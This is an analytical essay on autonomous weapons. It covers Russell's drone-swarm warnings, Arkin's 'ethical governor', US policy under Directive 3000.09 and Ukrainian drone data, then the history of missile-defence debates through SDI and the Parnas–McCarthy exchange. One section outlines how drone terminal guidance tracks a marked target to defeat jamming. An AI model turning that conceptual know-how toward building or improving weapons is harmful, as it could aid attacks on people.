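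Russell cites Libya as an early example. A 2021 United Nations report described Kargu drones that in 2020 "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters there. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack, though the word "remotely" leaves some doubt. The episode still shows how easily such weapons can reach a war despite a complete embargo on arms sales to the country.

Defenders reply that new weapons rarely favour one kind of group for long. In the discussion under Bogosian's post, one contributor argued that if terrorists could build insect-sized drones, the police could use similar ones to find their workshops. Armies can also be slow to adopt inventions. An example from the same discussion is that German gunsmiths made revolvers in the sixteenth century, but armies did not widely adopt repeating firearms until the nineteenth. Drones have spread much faster, but Scharre said that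 the tens of thousands in Ukraine were still mostly under remote control and did not really work together, so they are not yet the coordinated swarms that critics fear most.

Remotely controlled drones would spread even without autonomy. Autonomy means a buyer needs fewer skilled pilots and a defender can no longer stop the drone by jamming its radio.

### Killing without many people

Russell most fears that the same saving in labour will make possible what he calls "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and their owner could send them all at once because nobody has to supervise each one.

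Mass attacks are difficult with remotely controlled drones because each attack needs a pilot. If an army has 1,000 pilots, and each can carry out an attack every 20 minutes during an eight-hour shift, they can make 24,000 attacks a day. A million attacks would take about six weeks. In that time victims could flee, other countries could intervene and some of the pilots might refuse to continue. A handful of people could order autonomous drones to attempt the same number in an afternoon.

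The drones would not have to be very reliable. Russell says that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an attacker who wanted better odds could send three. If the three failed independently, at least one would work 99.2% of the time. This is partly why he regrets that both sides of the debate have concentrated on accuracy. Better recognition could make the weapons more dangerous, since a swarm might pick out all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or the members of one religion.

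Russell also compares the drones with nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and destroys what the attacker may have wanted to capture, whereas a swarm of drones would leave the buildings standing. Its owner could kill ten people, then a thousand, then a hundred thousand, without ever crossing a line that would force other countries to respond.

Russell admits the scenario is speculative. When he presented it to diplomats in 2017, together with *Slaughterbots*, a short film about such drones, the Russian ambassador angrily called it science fiction and said the weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Most of the components already existed, but that does not mean a million drones would work together. Tiny drones have little battery power, so someone would have to bring them close to their victims. Walls, nets and closed windows would stop some, and armed forces are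 developing lasers and microwave weapons against the rest. The Kargu, which is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive, is very different from the drone Russell describes.

Mass killing does not require advanced technology, as the Rwandan genocide shows. But the organisers of that genocide had to recruit and incite a great many killers. The autonomous weapons in Russell's scenario would remove the need to recruit so many people, which remote control alone would not do.

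Russell hopes governments will treat the danger as they once treated germ warfare. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass extermination. Richard Nixon became convinced that they would ultimately make America less secure, and he renounced them in 1969. A rich country with a powerful army has little to gain from a weapon that lets poorer enemies kill on the same scale. The comparison works best for tiny drones that hunt people and is much weaker for autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft, which are expensive and may give a rich country an advantage. After Russell's talk in 2015, the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and the British were not, and he suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who might build the weapons.

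## The case for delegating lethal force

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump said that artificial intelligence can protect American troops, make military operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, and keep the country ahead of rivals who care little for human oversight. Military planners add that a weapon must sometimes act alone because the enemy has jammed its radio or an attack arrives too fast for a person to respond.

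Supporters of delegating lethal force have to show that it brings some benefit that remote control, or better information for a human commander, would not. Answering the three objections would not be enough, because a weapon could be open to none of them and still be useless.

### A machine that can afford to wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 2007 report on research funded by the US Army, that machines could behave better than soldiers. He began with how badly some soldiers behave. In 2006 an army mental health team had conducted an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or wrecking their property when there was no need. Seventeen per cent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said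 they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to have mistreated somebody.

A robot feels no anger, and Arkin also thinks it could hold its fire for longer because it has no life of its own to protect. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores the signals to stop. The driver may be a bomber, or he may not have seen the signals. A soldier who waits to find out may die, so he shoots, and American troops in Iraq killed whole families this way. A robot could wait, and if the driver was a bomber, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier.

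Arkin adds that people under stress tend to see what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had reported a fighter diving towards the ship, although the ship's computers recorded the aircraft climbing.

Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to make a robot obey the law, naming it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It is a separate program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It permits a shot only if at least one order requires the attack and no prohibition forbids it, so the default is not to fire. Programmers write the prohibitions as logical statements, based on the law of war and the rules for the mission. If an attack passes this test, the governor estimates how much civilian damage the available weapons and firing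 positions would do, and searches for a combination that destroys the target with the least harm. If every combination does too much harm, it blocks the attack.

Arkin also proposed a component that imitates guilt. When a strike does more damage than the software predicted, the robot's guilt score rises. Once the score passes a threshold, the robot cannot use some of its weapons until people have reviewed the mission.

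He and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. They based one scenario on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack; the American forces had also held their fire. This shows that software can apply such a rule once somebody has entered the location of the cemetery and identified the fighters. In a war, the software would get those facts from maps and sensors. If the recognition program labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will approve the shot and record that it obeyed every rule.

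Arkin presented his claim as a research hypothesis, and he later supported a moratorium on the weapons until they could meet his standard. His argument is therefore partly a forecast about technology. The survey shows that soldiers could behave better, but not that engineers can build a machine that improves on them. The survey also mostly covers misconduct during searches and patrols, such as kicking civilians and smashing furniture, where a drone that hunts vehicles would not replace soldiers.

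Some of the advantages do not require autonomy. A robot at the checkpoint can wait just as long if a person operates it from a bunker a mile away. An army could also fit the governor to a remotely controlled weapon, where it would block an angry operator's unlawful shots without choosing targets. Arkin would need to show that a machine acting alone does better than a person whose shots a machine can block, and a survey of soldiers who had no such machine cannot show that.

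Whether the robot holds its fire also depends on whether its owners are willing to lose it. If it is guarding a barracks, the people inside will be at risk while it waits, and a commander with only two robots may order the robots to defend themselves.

### The American paper of 2018

The American government relied on technology that already existed when it made the humanitarian case to the CCW in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). The paper covers five kinds of benefit:

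- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves if they miss
- software that helps commanders see where civilians are
- better estimates of what a strike will do
- weapons that identify and follow their targets more accurately
- robots that give troops less need to fire at once in self-defence

The examples are more solid than Arkin's forecast, but most don't involve delegating the choice of target. A shell that self-destructs before it can land on a village may save lives, but a person still aims it. Only the fourth benefit clearly involves weapons that select their own targets. An army could have the other four and still require a person to choose every target.

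Greater precision also does not determine how often an army attacks, or whom. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that target-recommending software let American forces strike Iran in 2026 at a pace that human analysts alone could not have sustained. It adds that the same operations produced documented targeting errors. A commander with a more accurate weapon can kill fewer civilians in the attacks he would have made anyway. He can also attack a house in a crowded street that he would previously have left alone, which makes the people in that street worse off. The governor would not prevent this, because it enforces whatever rules and target lists its owners provide.

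### The duty to spare soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that commanders must not expose their soldiers to lethal risk unless the risk achieves something good that safer means could not. If an army has a robot that can defuse a roadside bomb and sends a sergeant to do it by hand, it wrongs the sergeant. Strawser thought the same reasoning obliges armies to replace crewed aircraft with remotely piloted ones where these work equally well.

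Rescuing a crew can put many more people at risk. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis of Ukrainian and Russian drone warfare by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rescue of two crew members whose American F-15E fighter went down over Iran on 2 April 2026. The operation involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, and nobody would have mounted it for a drone.

Strawser was writing about remotely controlled weapons. Five years later, he and two other philosophers argued that machines cannot kill for the right reasons. The two positions are compatible because the duty he described, to give soldiers safer means of fighting, applies only where those means are otherwise just. Anyone who uses that duty to defend autonomous weapons first has to answer the objection that using them is intrinsically wrong.

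Remote control already takes the pilot out of the cockpit, so autonomy protects soldiers only if it removes some further risk. It could do so in Ukraine, where drone teams often work within range of enemy drones that target them. The typical first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot steers into its target using video goggles. CSIS estimates that one successful strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. If drones could carry out the attack on their own, fewer people would have to be within the enemy's range, which is a real advantage for a country short of soldiers.

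However, soldiers are also supposed to accept some risk for the sake of civilians. Suppose a platoon could either search a building room by room or send in a machine that would save three soldiers but kill two more residents than the search would. The machine would shift part of the risk from soldiers, who are paid and armed to face it, to residents, who are not. The duty to spare soldiers therefore supports autonomous weapons only if they are also good enough at sparing civilians, so this argument too depends on Arkin's forecast.

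### What jamming does to a drone

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and one to carry video back. A jammer blocks the command link by transmitting noise on the same frequency, so that the drone's receiver cannot pick out the commands. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is at distance *D* from the drone and a jammer of equal power is at distance *d*, the jammer's signal is (*D*/*d*)² times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone.

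Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the tank he wants to hit, and the tank carries a jammer. When the drone is 1 km from the tank, the noise is 100 times as strong as his commands, and at 100 metres it is 10,000 times as strong. Radios can resist some of this by jumping between frequencies or using directional antennas, but the drone is most likely to lose contact in the last part of the flight, when small corrections matter most. Hills and trees make this worse because they block the video signal as the drone descends.

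Terminal guidance lets the drone complete that last part without the pilot:

1. The pilot flies to within sight of the target, often a few hundred metres away, and marks it on the screen.
2. A small computer on the drone stores the patch of the image inside the mark.
3. In each new video frame, the software searches near the last position for the area that best matches the patch, and updates the patch as the target grows larger.
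4. It measures how far the target has moved from where it should appear in the image, and the flight controller turns the drone to correct the difference.
5. The drone repeats this many times a second until it hits the target or loses track of it.

A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and jamming no longer matters during that time. The software steering it can still fail if smoke hides the target, if the vehicle drives behind a house, or if two similar trucks pass each other. The pilot may also be unable to call off the attack if a child runs into view.

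The pilot still chooses the target, so the success of such drones in Ukraine is good evidence that machines can steer under jamming but much weaker evidence that they can choose what to attack. Following a patch of an image for 20 seconds is far easier than searching a village and deciding which of its trucks belong to the enemy.

Ukraine and Russia also counter jamming in a way that keeps a person in control. Many of their drones now trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, but its wide use shows that jamming creates a need for an alternative to ordinary radio, not necessarily for autonomy.

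Americans for Responsible Innovation add that autonomous weapons are most fragile in the conditions that make them useful. An enemy who can jam a radio link can probably also set out decoys, and once the link is lost, nobody can correct the weapon or call it back. Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone out of contact can meet this requirement only through limits set before launch, such as a boundary, a time limit and a rule to abandon the attack when in doubt.

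### How good the figures from Ukraine are

The most widely repeated estimate of what terminal guidance achieves comes from an earlier CSIS report, published in March 2025, by Kateryna Bondar, who also co-wrote the later CSIS analysis. She wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so armies might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a 12% success rate means using about eight drones per success on average, and a 75% rate means using 1.3.

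Outsiders cannot check the estimate because the flight records behind it are not public. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill, which means 20% to 40% reached them. If terminal guidance does achieve 70% to 80%, it multiplies Bondar's starting rate by 3.5 to eight, but Watling and Reynolds's by only 1.75 to four. They also found that most of the drones that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them.

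The success rate also depends on whether counting starts at launch or at lock-on. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 50 to weather, faults and gunfire before the pilots can mark a target. If terminal guidance then brings 40 of the other 50 to their targets, the unit can accurately report a success rate of 80% for drones that locked on, or 40% for drones launched. Better pilots may also receive better equipment, which would make the software look more effective than it is. A fair trial would give the same crews otherwise identical drones, switch on the guidance in a random half of the drones, and count every launch.

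The figures from 2026 are less informative about autonomy because they cover every kind of drone, including the many that a pilot steers all the way to the target. According to CSIS, drones accounted for roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones without naming who made the estimate. Ukraine's government holds better records because it rewards drone units for hits that they document on video, but this gives the units a reason to overcount, and the government has a reason to publicise success.

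These figures can support the claim that guidance saves drones and soldiers, but they are not evidence for the humanitarian argument, because none of them measures civilian harm.

It is also unclear how far either side has gone beyond terminal guidance. CSIS write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, in which a drone plans its route, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. They say Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later in the same analysis, they urge America to hurry because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end autonomy. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation, however, are already routine in Ukraine.

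### Attacks that are too fast or too many

A ship's gun such as Phalanx has an effective range of about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in five seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second in less than two. No sailor could approve each burst in that time. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack, but would exempt defensive systems of this kind.

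This is probably the most secure argument for delegation, because it rests on distance and speed and requires no forecast. But it covers only a narrow class of weapons. The gun shoots only at objects that are already attacking, usually with few civilians nearby. An infantryman in a trench will still be there in a minute, so having a machine select him a few seconds sooner seldom helps much. The argument extends to attack only when the target is about to disappear, such as a missile launcher that fires and drives away.

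Large numbers of drones can overwhelm human operators, just as fast weapons can. By CSIS's count, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of 171 a day, and they tend to come in waves. If every interceptor needs its own pilot, the defender may run out of pilots before running out of interceptors. Letting software assign and steer the interceptors would help, and the drones they target have nobody on board. But attackers are short of pilots too, and software that solved that problem would let them send larger waves.

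### Rivals who will build them anyway

The competitive argument is that abstaining would protect nobody, because other states will build the weapons whatever one country does. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* turns this into a moral argument, saying that a government has a duty to protect its citizens' rights and can do so only while it controls its territory. Asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a revolutionary weapon means asking their people to risk conquest, so anyone who asks this needs a reason as weighty as national defence.

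The argument that governments must defend their citizens is persuasive for a country that faces invasion, provided autonomous weapons would help to stop it. The article admits that their military value is "somewhat speculative" and then assumes a large advantage, partly because the debate would matter little without one. A critic can accept the duty to defend citizens and still doubt that these weapons fulfil it. The duty is to choose an effective defence, which may be jammers, nets, shelters or more artillery.

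CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that America cannot learn as fast by deliberating. It compares the software that coordinates large numbers of drones with the first nuclear weapon, which it says gave the owner a strategic advantage for a generation. The comparison is weak, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later and software is much easier to steal than plutonium. CSIS's narrower proposal, to experiment now in exercises that America controls, is more convincing, because it would show how the weapons fail without using them in war.

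The competitive argument leaves out that two states can both end up worse off by building the weapons than if neither had. Suppose each state rates having the weapons alone at 4, neither having them at 3, both having them at 2, and only its rival having them at 1. If the rival builds, a state gets 2 by building and 1 by abstaining. If the rival abstains, it gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. Building is better either way, so both build and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had abstained.

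Given those ratings, the argument is therefore sound advice to one state acting alone. But it treats the race as fixed, although each state's decision to build is one reason the other builds. The result also depends on how highly the states rate being the only one with the weapons. If they rated that at 2.5, because it would frighten the rival or because the weapons would soon spread to militias, neither would want to build first as long as it trusted the other to abstain. The claim that rivals will build anyway is a prediction about their ratings, and the states making it have rarely shown how they know.

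Those rivals will see American spending as a response. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS, and the budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still a proposal, and that Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to establish a path to it by 1 October 2027. Russian or Chinese planners could cite any of this to justify their own funding requests.

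### What American policy requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

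Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Before fielding, they must also see realistic tests against an enemy who tries to interfere, a completed legal review, and a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures. If the algorithms, targets or setting change substantially, the approval process starts again.

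Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review, though they still need testing and legal review:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | No, because it defends a crewed vessel against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from attacking drones | No, for a similar reason |
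| Autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy radars without physical force | No, because it is non-lethal |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes, twice |
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people by itself | Yes, twice |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive also sets no maximum error rate. Officials are to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but they decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

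The directive requires permission for the two types of weapon in the last two rows of the table, but bans neither. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Breaking Defense quoted the explanation that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive sets out how to win approval for weapons that choose their own targets, though officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

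Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Analysts disagree about what the update should change. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, while Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing terms. A Senate panel has also approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

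It is difficult to tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's separate guidelines for responsible AI. It had surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the guidelines had permission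 to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

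## Missile defence: whether it could work and whether it was needed

The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons mostly in secret, but it has had to justify missile defence in public, which must also act faster than people can decide. Since the 1960s, scientists have argued over whether missile defence could stop nuclear missiles and whether it would make the United States safer.

Whether missile defence can work depends largely on how a long-range missile flies. In the boost phase, the missile's rockets burn for three to five minutes and lift it above the atmosphere. It then releases its warheads, often about ten, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, which may last only 40 seconds, the warheads fall through the air to their targets.

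### Sentinel and Safeguard, 1967 to 1972

In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a light defence of American cities against the few missiles that China might soon have. In the same speech he argued that a heavy defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, because the Soviets would build enough missiles to overcome it. Sentinel had two types of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would attack warheads in space, and Sprint would attack any that reached the atmosphere.

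The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had both advised the government, criticised the plan in Scientific American in March 1968. Much of their case was about whether it could work. There is no air in space, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead thousands of times heavier. An attacker can surround each warhead with balloons that look like it on radar. Air drag strips the balloons away when they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then it is too late for Spartan to fire. Nuclear explosions at high altitude would also leave clouds of charged particles that block radar, and the defender's own interceptors could create some of these clouds.

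Bethe thought some missile defences could work. In Senate testimony he called Sentinel's components "well designed" and accepted that Sprints could protect the silos of America's Minuteman missiles, according to Time's *The ABM*. Sprint can wait until the air has separated the warheads from the decoy balloons, but waiting means it can defend only a small area, and some warheads will still get through. That is not tolerable for a city like Chicago, but it may be for a field of concrete silos, since the country needs only some of its missiles to survive.

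The critics' other main argument was that the defence was not needed. If it seemed likely to work, the Soviet Union would add missiles until it was sure of getting through, and both countries would have spent a great deal without becoming safer. The Americans were already reacting this way to Soviet defences. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) noted that the Soviets were deploying defences around their cities and that the United States was hurrying to fit its missiles with decoys and similar devices in response. The task force had meant to keep to technical matters, but found that the question of need "inevitably arose" and concluded that America needed a defence too. Its evidence could support the opposite conclusion, since Soviet planners would presumably react as the American ones had.

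The two arguments are compatible, because a defence can provoke a reaction even if it doesn't work. A military planner cannot count on the enemy's system failing, since he doesn't know how well it works and will be blamed if he underestimates it. The Soviets might therefore build more missiles even against a defence that balloons could defeat. Bethe expected China to react too, although its missiles did not yet exist. According to Time, he thought the American defence would probably determine how China deployed them.

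Many of the people who turned against Sentinel did so because they didn't want nuclear weapons near their homes, and didn't care whether the system would work or was needed. *Stopping Sentinel*, a history of the campaign, describes how opponents in Seattle wrote to newspapers and city officials around the country to find out where the Army planned to build. By the summer of 1968 they could show that in at least seven of the first ten locations the proposed sites were very close to population centres.

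On 14 March 1969 Richard Nixon moved most of the defence away from the cities, renamed it Safeguard and made protecting missile silos its first task. This met some of the feasibility objections, because a defence of silos can be useful even if some warheads get through. It also weakened the claim that the defence would provoke the Soviets, since protecting American silos does not stop Soviet missiles from reaching American cities. Within a week, the Federation of American Scientists still opposed the altered system in *New FAS Statement Opposing ABM* (1969), published in the FAS Newsletter.

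Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research, told a House committee in *York Testifies on ABM* (1969) that he shared Nixon's aim of keeping the American deterrent credible, but he disagreed about the means. In Scientific American that August, York pointed out that a defensive missile has to sit ready for years and then fire at exactly the right second, after only minutes of warning. It needs a hair trigger to be sure of meeting a surprise attack, but also a stiff trigger, because it carries a nuclear warhead and must never go off by mistake. York thought no designer could satisfy both demands. The need for speed would also push senior people out of the decision, and he feared that power over life-and-death choices was passing from statesmen to technicians, and from human beings to machines.

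York's warning concerns both whether missile defence could work and whether it was needed. An interceptor that fires at a flock of geese has malfunctioned, but handing the decision to a computer is a drawback even when the computer is right. He separated the two questions more clearly when he discussed launch on warning, a policy of firing America's missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* recounts that in 1969 York considered the policy "technically viable" but opposed it because it could let a small attack, an accidental launch or a false alarm start a nuclear war.

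On 6 August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of cutting off money for Safeguard. The amendment failed on a 50–50 tie, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added a vote against it. Three years later Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two small defended areas, reduced to one in 1974. Garwin (2001) writes in *Missile Defense* that the two countries had lived with their vulnerability to each other's missiles for years, and that the treaty codified it.

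The United States built one Safeguard site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, and abandoned it almost as soon as it was ready. Missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which American engineers had developed partly to defeat Soviet interceptors, lasted much longer. York discussed this connection in his April 1970 statement to a Senate subcommittee. The United States began to deploy these missiles in 1970 and continued after the treaty, and the Soviet Union later followed. This supports the critics' claim that defences stimulate new offensive weapons, but it also shows that limiting the defences was not enough to get rid of those weapons.

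### What Reagan asked for

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He hoped Americans could one day feel secure without having to threaten retaliation. The programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984), Bethe and Garwin, now writing with Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall, explained that Reagan's goal was far harder than Nixon's. Each side could send about 10,000 warheads, and a handful could devastate a large city. To protect the whole country, a defence would have to destroy nearly all the warheads, which meant hitting most of the missiles in the boost phase, before they released their warheads.

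A missile in its boost phase, while its engines are burning, is large, fragile and easy to see. But it rises thousands of miles from America, so the defender has to shoot from space, and the attacker can shorten the time available. The American MX missile burned for 180 seconds and reached an altitude of 200 km. A redesigned version could burn for only 50 seconds and finish burning at 90 km. After the boost phase, each missile might release 100 empty balloons weighing 100 grams each and hide its warheads in identical ones. If 1,400 Soviet missiles all got that far, the defence would face about 140,000 empty balloons. Cruise missiles would fly too low for the space weapons to hit.

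Bethe and his colleagues also questioned whether the defence was needed. Neither government would know how well its own or its rival's defence worked, so both would enlarge their missile forces to be certain of getting through. In a crisis, each would have more reason to strike first. Weapons in orbit could also destroy satellites, which are far easier to hit than missiles, and could blind an enemy's early-warning system in minutes. The United States could thus spend vast sums on weapons that frightened the Soviet Union without protecting American cities.

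The physicists' feasibility argument relied on burn times, orbits and air drag, which an opponent could check. Rebecca Slayton's *Speaking as scientists* compares how physicists and computer professionals argued about SDI. Slayton finds that the physicists reached a measure of consensus because they could appeal to natural laws. The computer professionals never settled their disagreement to the same degree.

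### Parnas's claim about the software

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, sat on the SDI panel for battle-management computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He wrote that he had never objected to defence work in general and had nothing to add to the political debate, and he confined his case to feasibility.

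Parnas first explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Most traditional machines behave continuously, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. If a bridge holds a ten-tonne lorry and a twelve-tonne lorry, an engineer can be confident that it holds an eleven-tonne one. But a program that correctly tracks ten missiles, and twelve, may crash at eleven because of one faulty line that runs only in that case. Large programs have far too many possible states to test them all, and mathematical proofs were not yet practical for sizeable programs.

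The SDI software had further problems of its own:

- Its authors would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day.
- It would run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons, and nobody could predict which of them would survive the attack.
- It would face strict deadlines under a workload that nobody could calculate in advance.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war.
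- The war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

Parnas thought the last two were especially serious, because in his experience military software became reliable only through use. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear war would not allow for this kind of debugging. He concluded, "We will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

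On Parnas's account, a lucky team might write a program that worked, but they could not find out that it did without fighting the war. This mattered for policy because Reagan wanted to stop relying on retaliation, and no president would scrap his missiles for a defence that might not work. John Shore made a similar argument in Neumann's *RISKS-1.10* (1985), an email digest about computer failures. Even if SDI worked perfectly, he wrote, nobody could establish that it did, so it was absurd to promise to dismantle American missiles in return for it.

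### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought Parnas's side was claiming too much. In messages in Neumann's *RISKS-1.2* (1985), he objected to computer scientists who called the SDI programs impossible "for fundamental computer science reasons". He knew of no accepted principle that rules out writing and debugging a mathematically possible program. Nobody had settled what physical devices the system would use, so nobody could say how hard its programs would be. He suspected that some critics had opposed SDI from the start and then looked for arguments, and he asked whether they hoped it would fail.

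Parnas answered that McCarthy was criticising something he had not read. Parnas had never said that any program was impossible to write. He had made the weaker, more defensible claim "that we cannot know that the program has been debugged".

Parnas had the better argument, since McCarthy's principle is about what programmers can write, not what they can know. But McCarthy's mistake is understandable, because the introduction to Parnas's essays says they will explain why the software is "unattainable". It also says that many computer scientists believe such systems cannot be built, and newspapers naturally reported this stronger claim.

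In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), McCarthy wrote that if a missile defence could be built, it should be. Complete protection would be great, and partial protection would still be good, because the balance of terror was a bad thing. He believed that programmers could write and verify the software if the physics allowed a defence, though he expected it to be quite difficult. Some critics feared that the Soviets would attack before the system was ready. McCarthy replied that neither superpower had ever given in to that temptation, partly because neither could be sure how much a new weapon would change. He added that "even if SDI works very well", perhaps nobody could be sure that it did.

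Parnas had said nearly the same thing. McCarthy treated the uncertainty as an advantage, because a Soviet leader who doubts that SDI works has less reason to panic. The same uncertainty would prevent an American leader from relying on SDI.

In *Statement on SDI*, a draft from December 1985, McCarthy tried to bring in evidence about past projects. He had the impression from newspapers that hardware caused far more failures in the space programme than software did. If so, he reasoned, software had never been the main problem, and SDI could afford to spend much more on it. He proposed a survey to check. The survey would have been worth doing but would not have answered Parnas, because NASA can test its rockets repeatedly and has no enemy trying to deceive it.

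Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, offered a better comparison. His system had to destroy any missile that veered towards a town without ever destroying a space shuttle by mistake, and nobody could test it fully without deliberately destroying a missile. He still judged its risk of failure acceptably low. His example shows that people sometimes trust software they have not tested under fully realistic conditions. But missile defence software must also deal with an enemy who can disguise its missiles, whereas a stray rocket's path depends only on physics.

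### The Eastport group's reply

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its conclusions in December 1985 as *Summer Study 1985*. It agreed with him on many points. The contractors had designed their weapons and sensors first and left the software to be added afterwards, at less than 5% of the cost. The panel warned that reliable software for such a design might be impossible to produce at any price.

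The panel proposed organising the satellites into small battle groups that could fight largely by themselves and pass only summaries up to the commanders. The contractors had assumed that a central system would track every object and assign each one to a weapon. Under the panel's design, some satellites would waste shots on targets that others had already hit, but the panel estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20%. It contrasted a missile defence, which can lose track of a missile and find it again a few moments later, with a bank, whose computers must agree on every transaction because losing even one makes the accounts wrong.

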